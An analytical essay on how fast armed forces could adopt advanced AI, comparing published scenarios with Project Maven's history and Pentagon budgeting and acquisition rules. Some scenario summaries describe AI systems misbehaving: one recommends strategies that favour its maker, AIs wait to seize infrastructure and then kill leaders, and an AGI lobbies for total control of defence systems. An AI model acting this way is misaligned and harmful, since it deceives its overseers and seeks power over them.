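*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, presents five scenarios with two endings each. CFG stopped updating the content in April 2025, the month AI 2027 appeared. The two works are not fully independent, since CFG thanks Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland for their input.

Adoption is slow in three of the scenarios. In one, "Plateau", AI progress slows, and complex businesses take "years, not months" to build AI into their work. Defence analysts conclude that AI will not give anyone a decisive edge. In another, "Big AI", capable agents spread through the economy, but neither the US nor China starts a full arms race, partly because both recognise how hard it is for governments to adopt the technology. In 2028, many companies have reorganised around AI, but most governments are still slow to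 adopt it.

"Diplomacy" gives the best account of why a military might be slow to adopt AI. Until late 2026, the American and Chinese defence departments do not know what AI companies have built for internal use, and bureaucracy keeps both countries from setting up a streamlined programme. The US tests a system for logistics and targeting support, but an internal audit finds that it keeps recommending strategies that favour the company that made it. CFG does not say how long this delays adoption. A real audit with that result would probably stop a programme for a long time, and a more capable model would not necessarily pass the next audit.

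In "Arms race", these obstacles mostly disappear. The CIA, the NSA and China's Ministry of State Security get early access to the best models in 2025. In late 2026 the President starts a secret joint project with the three leading AI companies, partly to build their systems into military and intelligence work. By mid-2028 AI can plan logistics and coordinate several theatres of war at once, and in wargames commanders only approve its plans. In one ending, China invades Taiwan in August 2028. By then both sides have largely automated their command structures, and retaliatory strikes launch within seconds.

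The armed forces in this scenario finish handing over command to AI before it is superhuman, so the lag is negative, though the US is projected to reach superhuman AI before 2029. China's handover is particularly hard to believe. In mid-2027 China refuses to use stolen American models in its military operations, for fear that their training data has been poisoned. Little more than a year later, it trusts its own models, trained with help from the stolen ones, to run much of a war.

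In "Take-off", the CFG scenario with the fastest AI progress, adoption is quick because agents use the same software as the people they replace and so need no installation or retraining. That reasoning is fair for office work, including a staff officer's spreadsheets, but it doesn't apply to a missile battery. CFG does allow more time for physical machines. The first mass robot factories open at the end of 2029 and make tens of thousands of humanoids a month, whereas AI 2027 has a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In the darker ending, the AIs first want control of economic, military and digital infrastructure, so they wait until early 2032, about three years after the first superintelligent agents go on sale. Small drones then kill dozens of leaders in a day.

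CFG's method helps explain why military adoption varies so much between scenarios. CFG says it derived the five scenarios from combinations of nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI can make AI research three times faster. It discarded or merged most of the 512 possible combinations. None of the nine conditions concerns how fast armed forces adopt AI, and neither do any of the 16 others that CFG considered and dropped. One of those 16 was a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning AI able to undermine nuclear deterrence. CFG treated it as a consequence of the other conditions, because superintelligence would probably be able to bring it about. But undermining deterrence would still take years if missile defences had to be built first.

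### A war that lasts 12 hours

*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an article from Marine Corps University Press, gives less space to procurement than the other scenarios do, although its publisher is military. It opens with a short story in which OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026. China follows in 2027 through theft and reverse engineering, and the US government seizes the American systems. Over the next three years, AGI produces about a century of scientific progress, including a defence that makes incoming missiles harmless. It then pleads for access to every American defence system, arguing that only AGI can stop China's AGI.

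It takes total control on 27 May 2030. Within 12 hours the Chinese AGI decides it faces a near-certain threat and responds. The two systems destroy each other invisibly, and nearly all advanced technology stops working. They cannot harm people directly, but they leave civilisation at a seventeenth-century level.

The story leaves three and a half years between AGI and the handover but does not use them for adoption. It mentions no network the AGI has to join and no unit that has to learn anything, and the handover itself takes a day. In reality, "all defense systems" would include radars, ships and warehouses that different contractors built decades apart and that often cannot exchange data. Somebody would have to connect them before an AGI could control them.

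Zweibelson pays little attention to this because an AGI that fights the way the article describes would have no use for an army of its own. The article's central idea is "phantasmal war", in which an AGI attacks a society's shared sense of what is real. It floods the public with convincing fakes, crashes markets and disables infrastructure, all without attribution. Soldiers never leave their barracks, because they no longer know what is happening or whether there is a war. But this is speculation about what AGI might do, and the article includes very little on how a panicking society behaves. Modern armies also have some practice at acting on orders when the news is unreliable.

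Zweibelson cites Aschenbrenner repeatedly and borrows his image of a century's progress in a few years. CFG similarly drew on the AI 2027 team. Several scenarios agree that superintelligence would transform war almost at once, but their writers have read and advised one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be.

### Four treatments of the adoption lag

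The scenarios treat the lag in four ways. A scenario might *model* the lag, giving the time a force needs and the reasons for it; *mention* it without saying how long it lasts; *assume it away*, so that a force has the new system when the plot requires it; or *bypass* it, by having AI win without the regular armed forces.

| Treatment | Where it occurs |
|---|---|
| Modelled | In none of these scenarios |
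| Mentioned, not timed | AI 2027 on the Pentagon in 2026; Situational Awareness on "frictions"; CFG's "Big AI" and "Diplomacy" |
| Assumed away | AI 2027 from mid-2028; "Arms race"; the handover in Zweibelson's story |
| Bypassed | AI 2027's appendix on robot armies; Aschenbrenner's hacking and small swarms; the darker ending of "Take-off"; phantasmal war |

Some works come close to modelling how long military adoption would take. "Plateau" gives a rough duration, but only for businesses. In AI 2040, governments spend years checking whether AI is trustworthy before it controls nuclear missiles, but this is a recommendation and covers only trust. The submarine example in Pruet and colleagues compares a faster pace of research with a real building schedule, but their paper makes no predictions about timelines, so it doesn't turn the comparison into a forecast. The paper also cites two studies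 by RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US military, as examples of work that considers several perspectives on AGI and international stability instead of committing to one.

Most of the scenarios in the table appear under more than one treatment. AI 2027 stops including the Pentagon's delay in adopting AI once the AI in the scenario is far more capable than anything its writers could observe. The omission is understandable, but it falls in the years when the military balance is supposed to change.

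### Which functions AI takes over first

The table compares the order in which AI takes over six military functions in each scenario. It shows when each function first passes to AI in a significant way, using the race ending for AI 2027 and "Arms race" for CFG. The last column lists what a force would need besides a capable model.

| Function | AI 2027 | Situational Awareness | CFG | Zweibelson | What it needs |
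|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Late 2026 | Among the first uses of superintelligence | 2025 | No date | Ways into enemy networks, permission to attack |
| Intelligence analysis | Late 2026 | No date | 2025 | No date | Classified data, secure computers |
| Weapons research | Late 2027 | From about 2028 | No date | 2028 to 2030 | Secret designs, laboratories, test ranges |
| Planning and command | Mid-2028 | "Soon", no date | By August 2028 | May 2030 | Live data from the whole force, legal authority, commanders' trust |
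| Autonomous weapons | 2029 | Small swarms first, robot armies later | By mid-2028 | No date | Factories, testing, trained units, legal approval |
| Logistics | No date | No date | By mid-2028 | No date | Records from every depot, vehicles, fuel |

Cyber operations and intelligence analysis are the first military functions given to AI in every scenario that dates them. Both suit early adoption because they already take place on computers, in agencies used to secrecy, and don't require new equipment to be manufactured. Intelligence analysis needs more classified data than hacking does, but a sceptical officer can check a report before acting on it.

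In CFG's "Arms race", a major cyberattack takes time to prepare and does limited damage. US Cyber Command starts looking for weaknesses in China's AI project after the theft of the American models, which lets China catch up by June 2027. The US attack in February 2028 knocks out much of the project's power supply and delays it by a month. China's counterattack on American power grids achieves less, because the data centres have gas generators. Aschenbrenner thinks superhuman hacking might shut down whole militaries. Some of the difference is because the attackers in "Arms race" are not yet superhuman. The predicted effects of hacking still range from a one-month delay to total defeat, and every scenario in which AI bypasses the armed forces by hacking requires an effect near the upper end of that range.

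Weapons research can start almost as early, since a model can work on a design as soon as it has the secret data. But each new weapon would still have to be manufactured, tested on a range and delivered to a unit. In *Situational Awareness*, factories go through a stage in which AI directs human workers before robots take over. Scenarios that start with research therefore show impressive AI early and tend to leave these slower steps for later, often without describing them.

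Countries may give military functions to AI in different orders, because autonomous weapons depend more on physical production than the other functions do. In "Arms race" the US has the better models, while China has the advantage in drone hardware, manufacturing and electricity. A country with China's advantages might field autonomous weapons in large numbers before it trusted AI with much else.

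The four scenarios barely mention logistics, although every other battlefield function depends on it. Only CFG gives a date for it. An AI could plan a supply route in seconds, but the plan would be usable only if the depots' records were accurate, and the trucks would still need as much time to drive the route.

The place of planning and command in the order of adoption is the hardest to justify. In AI 2027, AI takes a large role in running the armed forces before the new weapons arrive. CFG's scenario moves from wargames to automated war within months. Aschenbrenner mentions AI command in passing, in a sentence about safety in *The Project* on superintelligent agents "that will soon be in charge of our economy and military".

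Command should be among the last functions given to AI by every requirement in the table except hardware. It needs no new factory, and a president can grant the authority with a signature, but it also requires accurate data from the whole force, units that can act on the AI's orders, and senior officers willing to answer for decisions they did not make. An AI with full authority over a badly connected army would have much the same problems as the generals it replaced, because it would send orders to units that could not receive them and base plans on supplies that were not there.

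## Project Maven, from a 2017 pilot to 100,000 users

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, is its best-known attempt to use modern AI in military operations, and it has run long enough to show how long each step of adoption takes. The programme includes computer vision models that find vehicles, people and other objects in pictures and video. The Maven Smart System, a software platform built by the data company Palantir, puts those detections on a map with other intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. Maven's AI is far weaker than anything in the scenarios, but the same armed forces would have to adopt the AI that the scenarios describe.

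### The first algorithms

In late April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed a memo setting up a team of six, led by a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor. The team had to deploy deep learning in a combat theatre within six months of receiving money. Outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem with plenty of data, where mistakes would not cost lives, and it chose drone video. Before the project, according to Allen (2017), a team of analysts on duty around the clock could study only a fraction of what one drone recorded, and spent much of its time counting cars and people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet.

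People labeled more than 150,000 images by hand to train the first models, and the team built its own computing clusters because the Pentagon's cloud was not designed for AI. Even so, analysts began using the algorithms on real drone missions in early December, about seven months after the memo.

It is less clear how much anyone used them. Allen, writing that same month, reported strong praise from users. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, and that more than half of its detections were wrong. Manson's account is probably more reliable, because she had hundreds of interviews and years of hindsight. The operators later found some use for the models with a contractor's help. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person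 in the bushes whom every human screener had missed.

By 2018 Maven was in use at more than 60 sites. That year Google, an early partner, decided not to renew its contract after its employees protested. The withdrawal did less immediate damage than the publicity suggested, because Google's algorithms remained in use in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

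### From drone video to targeting

Maven's first users saw its detections in the programs they already used to watch drone footage. In 2018 Cukor began working with Palantir and others on a dedicated platform, and Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, started testing it for targeting in 2020. According to Breaking Defense's *New contract expands Maven AI’s users ‘from hundreds to thousands’ worldwide* (2024), starting in 2021 Palantir gave the prototype to small groups at the Joint Staff and five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport.

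Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave the corps a real war to support. By May, after some technical trouble, it was frequently sending the Ukrainians "points of interest", a euphemism for possible targets. Kraus reports that it sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

In 2022 the Pentagon decided to split most of Project Maven between two bodies. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery, would take the computer vision work, and the Chief Digital and AI Office would take most of the rest. Congress then missed its budget deadline and passed a stopgap that barred funding for new moves like this one. Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* that a senior official at the AI office said in October the stopgap was the only thing delaying the whole transition. The computer vision work moved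 to the NGA in January 2023, according to the agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered another move, which put the Smart System wholly under the AI office.

### From sensor to strike

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by a Washington think tank, and a public demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, show how a strike passes through the software:

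1. The platform gathers drone video, satellite images, radar data, documents and reports on friendly units. The version at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer vision models mark possible targets, for instance with a yellow box on the video.
3. An analyst checks the label and, with a few clicks, turns the detection into a proposed target.
4. The software suggests which aircraft or weapons could hit it and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
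5. A person chooses one, and the request goes up the chain of command for approval.
6. Staff watch the result on the same screens and record the damage.

Before this, people carried detections by hand from one program to the next, sometimes as printouts. Cukor says analysts spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Stanley said in March 2026 that Maven had replaced eight or nine systems, and by September the number was "six, eight, ten" (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*), so the count is rough. Language models now also let users question the data in plain English.

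Humans still approve every strike, at least formally. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, July 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper's promise that they always will. But one officer told Manson about agreeing with the algorithm in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." An officer who works like that still has the authority to decide but exercises very little judgment, which is a step towards delegation even though no rule has changed.

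### What the exercises measured

The most quoted result comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps practises the whole process of finding a target, checking that it is lawful, assigning it to a unit and firing. The exercises begin with simple simulations and build up to firing live rounds at practice targets. They were timed to match 90-day development cycles, so engineers could soon see whether a change to the software had helped.

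*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people using the software matched the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

The comparison between the two cells is rough. Probasco wanted to explain how the corps built the system, and she used interviews, data from the corps and a visit to one exercise in June 2023. She publishes no target counts or error rates for either cell because the system is in operational use, so it is unclear what "match" means. The 2023 cell was also shooting at practice targets rather than fighting a war as the 2003 cell was, and the same unit did not run the exercise without the software. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, said the team had matched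 and even exceeded the old cell, and the 2026 paper by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mentions the result again, but they are repeating one finding. The system still very likely saves a lot of staff, because so much of the old work was copying data between systems.

Whitworth, then the NGA's director, also said that one unit had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes in a recent exercise. Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, each person in a cell of 20 doing nothing else would have 72 seconds per decision.

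CSIS reports that Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before the system existed. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley put the total at 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures come from a war rather than a practice range, but they also depend on how many aircraft and bombs were available and how many targets planners had already chosen. They don't show how many of the targets were the right ones.

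### Contracts, NATO and the services

Until mid-2024 the prototype had a limit on the number of users. In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million, which removed the limit at the five commands and the Joint Staff from 1 June. In September a further contract of $99.8 million opened the system to all the services, according to GovConWire's *Palantir Receives $100M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Expansion* (2024). The Pentagon raised the first contract's ceiling by $795 million in May 2025, to nearly $1.3 billion. Officials would not say which units would get the new licences, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025). The Pentagon does not have to spend up to the ceiling, and the procurement-data site HigherGov lists about $329 million committed so far, roughly a quarter of it.

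NATO bought its own version of Maven on 25 March 2025, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). Lawrence reported that the purchase took six months from writing the requirement, making it one of the quickest in the alliance's history. Staff at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre were training on the system by August. The defence publisher Janes reports that it reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, about 21 months after NATO wrote the requirement. This meant that the system had met the command's requirements and passed security checks for classified networks.

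US Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered on 9 March 2026 that the Maven Smart System become a program of record, with its own line in the budget, by the end of September. His memo contained almost two dozen instructions, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Every combatant command was already using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Marine Corps had bought a licence for the whole service in September 2025, and from 1 October 2026 it told units at every level to give accounts to authorised staff. In November the Coast Guard included Maven in its modernisation plan, according to Harper's *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (2026).

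### User numbers

| Date | Reported users | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | No count, but over 60 sites | Maven detections in existing video software |
| 2021 | Small groups at six headquarters | Smart System prototype |
| March 2024 | Under 5,000 | Implied by Whitworth's growth figures |
| May 2024 | Hundreds | Smart System prototype, according to Palantir |
| January 2025 | Under 10,000 | Implied by Whitworth's growth figures |
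| May 2025 | 20,000 | Active users of Maven through more than 35 tools |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 | People "using Maven", according to a Pentagon official |
| September 2026 | Over 100,000 | The same official's count |

The figures for March and May 2024 don't match because Whitworth counted everyone who reached Maven's data through other military software, while Palantir counted people with access to its prototype. The later totals may not be fully comparable either.

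Taken at face value, the figures imply that the number of users grew at least twentyfold in the 30 months from March 2024 to September 2026, doubling about every seven months. This is close to Palantir's claim of every six. James Mazol, the official who gave the two 2026 figures, linked the latest growth to the war with Iran. An average of at least 6,000 people joined each month in 2026, up from under 4,000 in the previous eight months. But the total had been doubling every six months before January and then took about eight months to double, so the war did not obviously increase the percentage growth rate.

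### How long each stage took

| Stage | Date | Time since the April 2017 memo |
|---|---|---|
| First use on real missions | December 2017 | 7 months |
| Prototype platform at several commands | 2021 | About 4 years |
| Frequent use in support of a war | May 2022 | 5 years |
| Contract covering every service | September 2024 | 7 years 5 months |
| Over 100,000 users | September 2026 | 9 years 5 months |

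Most of the early delay was technical. The first models were too inaccurate to be worth an operator's attention, and they got worse when the weather changed. Palantir and its partners spent years getting access to data, removing errors and converting formats so that one screen could show everything. A much more capable AI could have shortened nearly all of this except getting access to the data, which required permission.

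After Russia invaded Ukraine, the delays look mainly organisational. The corps was regularly sending targets from the system by May 2022, yet the limit on users stayed for another 25 months. Engineers were still improving the software during that time, so the wait had some use, but the limit itself was contractual. Probasco also found that, earlier, shifting the project from intelligence towards artillery had taken money from the intelligence community's original plans, and that some soldiers had distrusted both the contractors and the AI.

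Training and doctrine came even later. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Probasco explains that the services do not really start on the DOTMLPF-P checklist, which includes doctrine and training, until they see a program of record. She blames the lack of that status for the absence of formal training and for a shortage of computing power that might otherwise look like a technical problem. Feinberg's memo gave the services that signal three years and ten months after the software had begun to prove useful in Ukraine. Better AI would have sped up the memo only if it had persuaded officials to write it sooner.

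### Slow adoption or a slow start

One reading of this history is that the Pentagon takes nine years to adopt AI, even with a deputy secretary's backing and flexible contracts. Maven is a flagship success, so the average project probably takes longer. A more hopeful reading is that the Pentagon spent the first seven years building a platform and has adopted it quickly since. NATO's 21-month timeline supports this second reading, because NATO bought a finished product and skipped most of the development.

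The hopeful reading fits better for any AI that can run inside the existing platform, because a better model could reach 100,000 people as a software update once it had passed the security checks. AI 2027 has generals getting access to Agent-5 in the month superintelligence arrives, and Maven makes that look more plausible than it would have in 2017. The nine-year figure is a better guide for systems that need new data connections, weapons or kinds of military unit.

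Probasco thinks Maven grew so quickly because it had "very little structure", and that making it a program of record earlier would have slowed it down. Units could try the software without waiting for a training course or a manual, but many still need both.

Maven is little help in estimating how long it would take to delegate strike decisions to AI. The Pentagon has kept those decisions with people as a matter of policy, not because it spent nine years trying to delegate them and failed.

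### Why accounts are a weak measure of integration

Having an account means only that someone can log in. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps provided accounts before it published its updated plan for using them. Officials said they would publish the plan separately. After NATO had installed its version at two headquarters, a vice admiral said that the alliance was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us", Janes reported.

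A force can use Maven regularly and still fight much as before. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Maven now handles logistics, readiness and budget data as well as targets, so some of the 100,000 users may be using it to look up spare parts. Others may need an engineer's help to use it. Palantir's staff worked next to soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises and went abroad with the corps, so even the unit with the most practice had not clearly adopted Maven.

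Better measures would be how many targeting cells have permanently shrunk, how many units can run the process without contractors, and whether supply keeps up with the faster pace of strikes. At the September 2026 conference where Mazol announced the 100,000 users, Stanley said the Pentagon was "really good" at tactical uses of its data but not at connecting its supply chains, and that it was still working out what a fight of 90 or 180 days would require.

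## The Pentagon's budget cycle and buying rules

Maven's users can get better AI through a software update because the platform, the contracts and the money already exist. A system that needs its own hardware and budget line has to secure those first. Congress appropriates the money, normally a year at a time, and the Pentagon decides what to ask for through a process called planning, programming, budgeting and execution (PPBE). Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara set up the first version in 1961. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a cycle typically begins more than two years before the year the Pentagon spends the money.

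### From a stated need to money

Suppose that in December 2027, the month superintelligence arrives in AI 2027's race ending, an admiral asks for a fleet of AI-controlled undersea drones to follow enemy submarines. The Pentagon is already sending the White House its request for fiscal 2029, the budget year that begins in October 2028, and it is too late to add the drones. The admiral's staff therefore aim for fiscal 2030.

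| Stage | Dates in this example | Months | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | December 2027 to February 2028 | 3 | Policy officials include the drones in the guidance on priorities |
| Programming | March to August 2028 | 6 | The Navy puts them in its five-year spending plan, and Pentagon analysts review it |
| Budgeting | September 2028 to January 2029 | 5 | The comptroller turns the plan's first year into a budget request, which goes to the White House in December |
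| Congress | February to September 2029 | 8 | The President submits the budget, and Congress amends and passes it |
| Execution | From October 2029 | | The Pentagon signs contracts and spends the money |

According to the Congressional Research Service, the two handovers usually happen in December and February. The earlier dates are approximate because the Pentagon's internal deadlines vary from year to year. The wait is 22 months, and it would be a year longer if the Navy left the drones out of its 2028 plan. In the race ending, new weapons are in the field sometime in 2029, but on the normal budget calendar the Pentagon could not start spending money on these drones until October 2029.

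A long wait also means that programmes fix their requirements years in advance. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, criticises this practice because it risks producing systems that are obsolete on delivery. That risk grows if AI improves as quickly as the scenarios assume.

### When Congress misses its deadline

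The 22 months depend on Congress passing a budget on time, which rarely happens. Congress usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps agencies running at the previous year's spending levels. According to the Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the Impact of Continuing Resolutions on DoD Acquisition Programs* (2025), the main constraints are that new programmes cannot start and existing ones cannot produce faster or spend at a higher rate. The admiral's drones would be a new programme, so they could not start under a continuing resolution.

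Fiscal 2027 began under a stopgap funding bill. Hadley (2026) reports in *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold* that the bill gave the Pentagon $838.5 billion instead of the $1.5 trillion it wanted, and that this was the 38th such start in 50 years. The Space Force had to hold its new programmes until December, according to Williams (2026) in *Space Force braces for stalled progress amid lack of full funding*. The stopgap was due to expire on 11 December 2026. At the end of November, Trapnell (2026) quoted a senator in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* who expected another stopgap, lasting until February or March.

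A similar delay in fiscal 2030 would push the drones' first funding from October 2029 to between December 2029 and March 2030, about 24 to 28 months after the admiral asked. Such a delay would be fairly typical. The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon Leaders Say the Budget Process Hurts National Security. They're Right* quotes a 2024 letter in which Lloyd Austin, then secretary of defense, counted 48 continuing resolutions since 2011, totaling almost five years.

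Congress can exempt particular programmes from the limits of a continuing resolution, so an AI programme with enough political support might not have to wait. For example, the White House has asked for extra money for the Golden Dome missile defence system in the next stopgap. The average delay from continuing resolutions is hard to estimate. Programme officials told the DoD OIG that the stopgaps had delayed new capabilities, but the Pentagon had not tracked the actual effects.

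### Routes around the slow path

The Pentagon has several faster routes, which people often mention together even though they solve different problems.

| Route | What it is | What it speeds up | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software pathway | Rules for software that developers keep updating | Requirements and new releases | Funding, network approval, training |
| Middle tier of acquisition | Rapid prototyping or fielding, each meant to take up to five years | Early reviews and paperwork | Unsolved engineering problems |
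| Urgent operational needs | A process for equipment that commanders need within two years | Requirements and the choice of a product | Invention, long-term support |
| Other transaction agreement | A contract exempt from most procurement rules | Negotiation, and the step from prototype to production | Funding, testing, training |
| Reprogramming | Moving money that Congress has already appropriated | The wait for the next budget | Congressional consent for large moves and most new starts |
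| DX rating | The highest priority for defence orders | The queue at a supplier | The supplier's total capacity |

The software pathway suits AI best. Programmes on it use short requirements documents and agree with users on what to build next. In March 2025 the defense secretary made it the preferred route for all software development in weapon systems. But software that controls a drone is of little use until the drone is built, and the pathway does not cover building it.

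The middle tier has a mixed record. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology, and that several ended without producing anything a unit could use. The F-15EX fighter entered with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. By contrast, GAO reported in June 2026 that the Army's three attempts at an augmented-reality headset over eight years had produced nearly 10,000 devices that did not meet soldiers' needs and would go into storage. A shorter process mostly helps when the engineering already works. Superhuman AI might solve more of the engineering before a programme enters the middle tier, which would make this route more useful than its record suggests.

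The urgent route has produced the fastest results, and mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq are the best example. It works by buying things that exist or nearly exist. The Pentagon's November 2025 *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* points out that no fully funded route yet combines urgent buying with the middle tier to deliver a "kill chain" within 24 months, even from commercial products. (A kill chain is the linked set of sensors, networks and weapons that finds and strikes a target.) So even reformers who wanted to go much faster were aiming to deliver within two years.

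AI 2027 gives OpenBrain's contract two of these advantages, an other transaction agreement and a DX rating. The agreement would help the Pentagon sign quickly with a company that is reluctant to follow defence accounting rules. If OpenBrain had competed for the prototype contract and the prototype worked, the Pentagon could also buy the finished product without holding another competition. But the agreement supplies no money and doesn't exempt a new programme from a continuing resolution.

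The DX rating would help OpenBrain if another defence supplier wanted the same scarce part, but it would not increase the supply of that part. The Columbia-class submarine has a DX rating, and GAO reports that its programme office still expects the first boat at least 18 months after the contracted delivery date.

### How long major programmes take

GAO measures the time from a programme's start to its initial operational capability, which usually means that some units have the system and can operate and maintain it. This marks fielding, which comes before adoption and integration. Of the 75 major programmes in the 2026 assessment, 43 had reached this point, after an average of 11 years (132 months). Another 17 expected to take an average of more than 12 years (149 months). The other 15 had a classified date or no date, and several of those were so late that they were working out new schedules.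 The true average is therefore probably longer.

These are the Pentagon's most expensive weapons, including submarines, bombers and nuclear missiles, so the figures have little bearing on an AI targeting aid. They are more relevant to the missiles and interceptors that both countries field in AI 2027 within 24 months of superintelligence.

Software can take as long as shipbuilding when a programme manages it the same way. In late 2025, the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling the new ground control system for GPS satellites, after more than 13 years of work and $7 billion in spending. GAO had warned in 2019 that the developers were not acting on users' feedback and that the list of unresolved problems was growing. A far better programmer could have written the code sooner, but would still have needed someone to ask users what was wrong.

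### Accreditation and testing

The Pentagon has to approve working software before it can run on a particular network. This approval, called an authority to operate, certifies that the security risks are acceptable. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney 2026), a paper by a US Navy officer, puts the usual wait at three to six months or longer in each of the three largest services. The paper cites no source, so the range is best read as a practitioner's estimate. The January 2026 AI strategy sets a goal of having the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release.

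The Army often needs a separate approval for each setting in which it uses a model. Permission to run a model on its office network, for example, doesn't cover a computer in a forward command post with a poor connection. If the Pentagon approved a whole platform, such as a shared AI service, each new model on it could rely partly on that approval.

Operational testers separately check whether ordinary troops can use the system under realistic conditions and whether it survives an attack. The Pentagon's guide to cybersecurity testing has six phases, and in the last one mock attackers target a unit that already has the system and has trained with it. Testers can't finish that phase until the unit has been equipped and trained, however good the AI is.

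The services also don't have to accept one another's test results. Courtney imagines an Air Force model that predicts faults in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, Navy testers would evaluate it from the beginning, with their own data and standard of proof. Some repetition is sensible because ships and aircraft differ, but much of it comes from the lack of a common standard. Courtney also points out that security and performance tests run separately, so a model could perform well in trials and still be easy for an enemy to manipulate.

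A capable AI could scan code for weaknesses, write test plans and analyse results in hours, but faster analysis wouldn't help much if the test data arrived late. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a Military.com article on an earlier GAO report, reports that Air Force officials working on the T-7A trainer aircraft had difficulty getting test data in time and struggled to transfer large files because of cybersecurity rules.

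### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

Officials and Congress know about most of these problems. A commission that Congress set up concluded in March 2024 that the budget process could not respond as quickly as the armed forces needed (Commission on PPBE Reform, 2024). The first of its 28 recommendations was a new system that would merge parts of programming and budgeting. That might save some of the 14 months the admiral's drone request spends inside the Pentagon, but it would not shorten the eight months in Congress or prevent stopgap funding bills.

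The November 2025 overhaul dealt with buying rather than budgeting. The Pentagon renamed its purchasing system the Warfighting Acquisition System and decided to group related programmes into portfolios, each under one official who could move effort from a failing project to a promising one. It also planned to match testing to the size and type of each programme and require designs with standard connections so that units could replace parts more easily.

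The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, which became law in December 2025, wrote part of this into statute. It requires the defense secretary to ensure that the acquisition system delivers "expeditiously", and it encourages buying commercial products. Its AI sections require a security policy within 180 days, protected environments for trying out models, and a team to assess them. The act also creates an AI Futures Steering Committee, whose remit includes artificial general intelligence. The assessment team has until June 2027 to produce its framework for testing models, six months before superintelligence arrives in the AI 2027 scenario.

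The Pentagon has been slower to issue guidance on buying AI. In 2023 GAO found that it had no department-wide guidance on how its components should acquire AI. Courtney argued in April 2026 that the new act and the January strategy set deadlines without guidance for buying staff on how to meet them, and proposed a binding instruction that would, among other things, require suppliers to document each model and its data in a standard form. Until such an instruction exists, each programme office has to work out its own approach, and some will repeat others' work.

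By late 2026 the reforms had changed offices and job titles more clearly than delivery times. The Army had appointed portfolio executives, and in February it opened an office to develop autonomous systems across all its portfolios, according to Soldier Systems' *US Army Activates CPE Mission Autonomy* (2026). On 3 December, GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* found that the services were still finalising their new policies. Some were reluctant to let portfolio managers make trade-offs, a main aim of the reforms, and they were having trouble integrating their separate processes for requirements, budgeting and buying.

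The programmes in the 12-year average began long before 2025, so the average doesn't show that the reforms have failed. It will take years to tell whether they have worked. The reforms also need staff to carry them out, and GAO found that most programmes it questioned had workforce problems and were not replacing the acquisition staff who left. *Durable Defense* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warns that the changes won't last without sustained support and deeper structural change.

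### Whether a crisis or a very capable AI removes the delays

The scenarios mostly assume that fear of China and good advice from AI would eliminate these delays. How far that is true depends on the cause of each delay.

| Source of delay | Examples | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory | Annual appropriations, the bar on new starts, operational tests before full production of major weapons | A vote in Congress |
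| Procedural | Internal budget deadlines, most of the wait for network approval, separate test standards | An order from the defense secretary, with AI doing much of the paperwork |
| Physical | Building drones and factories, trials at sea, training crews | Money and good management, and then only in part |

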